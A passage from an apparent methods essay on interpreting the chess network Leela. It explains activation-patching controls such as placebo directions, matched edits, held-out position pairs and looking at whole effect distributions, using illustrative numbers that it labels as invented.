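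The straight lines also predicted steps that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. But they chose components whose weights were clearly connected with words for truth or falsity, so the proportion that opposes the main signal may differ elsewhere. They also report that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited. That figure may not apply to Leela, because the models they studied don't rescale the residual stream itself between layers.

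A similar test on Leela would insert a blend of the clean and corrupted vectors, change the proportions in steps, and measure a suspected compensating head at each step. As a side effect, blending two equally long vectors produces a shorter one unless they point the same way. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the midpoint is 5% shorter.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead removes a known component first and then checks which others have become more important. For L12H12, an experimenter would noise that head, patch the others in turn, and compare their effects with those in the intact network. Only the 48 heads in layers 13 and 14 can react to the missing information. No head can react to a patch on L14H3, because it is in the last layer and the other heads there receive the same input as before. Its large effect on the evaluation is therefore less likely than L12H12's to be underestimated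 because other heads reacted.

### A placebo with a larger effect

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows how a convincing patching result can fail a good control. It examines absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to play chess without search. A piece is absolutely pinned when it can't legally move because doing so would expose its own king to an enemy rook, bishop or queen.

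A linear probe identified pins much better than probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained network's activations or with random labels. The researchers then shifted the activations along the direction that distinguishes positions with a pin from those without. This changed the value prediction, which might suggest that the network uses information about pins to evaluate positions.

The study also compared the pin direction with a placebo, a direction for the broader concept of a king being aligned with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, whether or not there is a pin. A shift of the same size along the placebo direction changed the value prediction more, even though the two directions were nearly at right angles. The effect of the pin direction therefore isn't good evidence that the network evaluates pins as such. The network may respond to alignment in general, or its value output may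 be sensitive to many meaningful directions. The study's abstract reports which effect was larger but not the size of either.

The placebo is a stricter control than a random direction. In a space of 768 dimensions, such as one square of Leela's stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$. A random shift therefore moves the activations along any particular direction the network uses by only about 4% of the shift's length, and almost any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. Two directions can also be nearly at right angles and still be related in meaning, since every pin involves the alignment that the placebo represents.

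The network sorts its value predictions into buckets, and the shifts changed the predicted bucket far more often than they changed the recommended move. That can happen if the predicted values of all the moves rise or fall together. For someone studying the evaluation, a value shift without a new move is still a real effect, though it doesn't show that the network would play differently.

Probes also detected pins best at a different layer from the one where shifting the activations had the greatest effect, both in this network and in a 9-million-parameter version. An experimenter who patched Leela only at the layer where a probe works best could miss the layer where patching has the greatest effect.

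The study used a network other than Leela, and it shifted activations along an average direction instead of copying them between two positions. Its results are still a reason to compare a located concept with a closely related one before attributing the effect to the located concept.

### Subtracting the effect of a matched edit

A placebo edit to a position resembles the edit under study but leaves the evaluation almost unchanged. In the pair for ordinary threats, White's bishop on d3 can capture a black knight on a6 but not on b6. A placebo edit for this pair moves the knight from a6 to b5, where the bishop can still capture it without being recaptured: `6k1/5ppp/8/1n6/8/3B4/5PPP/6K1`.

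Moving the knight from a6 to either b6 or b5 shifts it by one square, keeps material equal, and increases the number of squares it can reach from four to six. But only the move to b6 removes the threat. The experimenter would still have to confirm that Leela gives nearly the same evaluation with the knight on a6 as with it on b5.

For the calculation, suppose that Leela gives White a win probability of 88% in the clean position, 30% with the knight on b6, and 87% with it on b5. The gaps in win log odds are then 2.84 for the threat edit and 0.09 for the matched edit. The experimenter noises the clean run at each site twice, once from each edited position. With $\Delta$ for the reduction in win log odds from a patch and $G$ for the gap, the corrected effect is

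$$C = \frac{\Delta_{\text{threat}} - \Delta_{\text{matched}}}{G_{\text{threat}} - G_{\text{matched}}}$$

The reductions in this table are also invented:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction when patching from the threat edit | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Reduction when patching from the matched edit | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Difference | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Corrected effect (difference divided by 2.75) | 0.38 | 0.05 |

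Most of site B's effect also appears when the threat is still there, so it probably comes from the knight's new location or from general disturbance, although the two sites look almost equally important before subtraction. The raw reductions should be subtracted before normalising, because normalising the matched edit by its own gap would divide 0.95 by 0.09 and give an effect of more than 10.

The experimenter should patch the square the knight leaves and the square it enters together. Patching only a6 before layer 0 removes the knight from the board whichever edit supplies the vector, so the two reductions would be identical. The subtraction also assumes that the disturbance and the real effect add in log odds, which may not hold when the evaluation is close to certain.

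Another weakness is that the matched edit may barely change the activations at the site being tested. The bishop on d3 attacks a loose knight both before and after the matched edit, so its square might hold almost the same vector. The control patch would then have no effect, and the experimenter still wouldn't know what an equally large, irrelevant change would do there. The experimenter should compare how far each edit moves the vector at the site. If the matched edit moves it much less, a better control might copy d3's vector from another position in which White also has a bishop there and the same chance of winning. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly recommends control patches that use unrelated states. Jenner and colleagues found that patches between unrelated puzzles make many parts of Leela look important, so this control probably overestimates the disturbance from a small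 edit.

### The same change in value for a different reason

A matched edit can show that an effect isn't just general disturbance, but not that it is specific to threats. Site A might instead encode Leela's overall evaluation that White is winning. The experimenter could test this by keeping the knight on a6 and removing some of White's pawns until Leela's win probability falls to about 30%. This changes the evaluation by the same amount as the original edit, but through material, with the threat to the knight still in place.

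| Effect of removing the threat | Effect of the matched edit | Effect of removing pawns | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Small | The site carries information about the threat |
| Large | Small | Large | The site carries an overall evaluation, or a total that combines material and threats |
| Large | Large | Large | The patch disturbs the network, whatever the edit |
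| Small | Small | Large | The site carries material, or something else that the missing pawns changed |

Without this comparison, an experimenter could easily mistake late sites for threat detectors. Any information that affects the win probability has to reach the value head, so sites near the output may respond to every edit that changes the evaluation.

Random squares are also useful controls, as in Jenner and colleagues' ablations, but they can be too easy to beat. If two near-identical positions produce almost the same vector on most squares, patching a random square hardly changes anything. A fairer control would patch squares whose vectors differ between the two runs about as much as the vector at the located site.

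### Damage that looks like recovery

General disturbance is often less likely to mimic a denoising effect than a noising effect. It can lower a confident evaluation in many ways, but it is less likely to make the network evaluate a level position as a clear win. If noising a site lowers the evaluation and denoising the same site restores it, general disturbance becomes a less likely explanation.

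This protection is weak if the corrupted position is nearly lost. Suppose the clean win probability is 88% and the corrupted one is 5%. A patch that wrecked the computation and left Leela with equal probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss would raise the win probability from 5% to 33%. In log odds, that recovers 46% of the gap, although the patch has supplied no information about the position. Experimenters can guard against this by checking all three probabilities and by including pairs in which the edit improves the player's chances. A site that carries the concept should push the evaluation towards whichever position supplied the activations.

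### Fresh pairs

A map of 960 sites will contain some large effects by chance. If no site had a real effect and each average had a standard error of 0.05, the largest of 960 independent averages would typically be about 0.16. The experimenter should therefore split the pairs into two sets before looking at any results, then use one set to choose the site and the other to measure its effect.

The prediction should be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the attacker's square at layer 6 accounts for 38% of the gap" rather than "d3 matters." If a new pair has a gap of 1.5 in win log odds, the predicted corrected reduction is 0.57. Defining the site by its role also lets the experimenter test positions where the attacker stands on a different square.

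New position pairs built the same way guard only against chance findings, because they repeat any flaw in how the original pairs were built. The head that Litman first took for a fork detector would have passed a test on more knight forks, and it failed only when he tried pawn forks in *Fork around and find out part 3*. A site that seems to represent threats should likewise be tested with rooks attacking bishops and pawns attacking knights, not only with more bishops attacking knights.

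### Why the average needs the distribution

An average effect can describe very different behaviour. Here are three invented sites, each tested on 100 pairs:

| Effects on win log odds | Mean reduction | Median reduction | Pairs with a reduction above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 5.0 in 10 pairs, none in the other 90 | 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| 1.5 in 50 pairs, −0.5 in the other 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

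The site that has an effect in only 10 pairs still has a mean effect more than three standard errors above zero, so a significance test wouldn't show that it has no effect in the other 90. It may respond to a particular tactic that happens to occur in those ten. The site with mixed signs raises the evaluation in half the pairs, but this can't be seen even from its median. A plot of all the effects would immediately distinguish the three sites.

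The experimenter should subtract the matched-edit effect within each pair before plotting, because subtracting an average could hide pairs in which the control had the larger effect. Pairs built from the same starting position aren't independent, so if an experimenter makes 1,000 pairs by editing 50 positions, the error bars should reflect variation between the 50 positions. One way to calculate them is to repeatedly resample whole positions together with all their edits.
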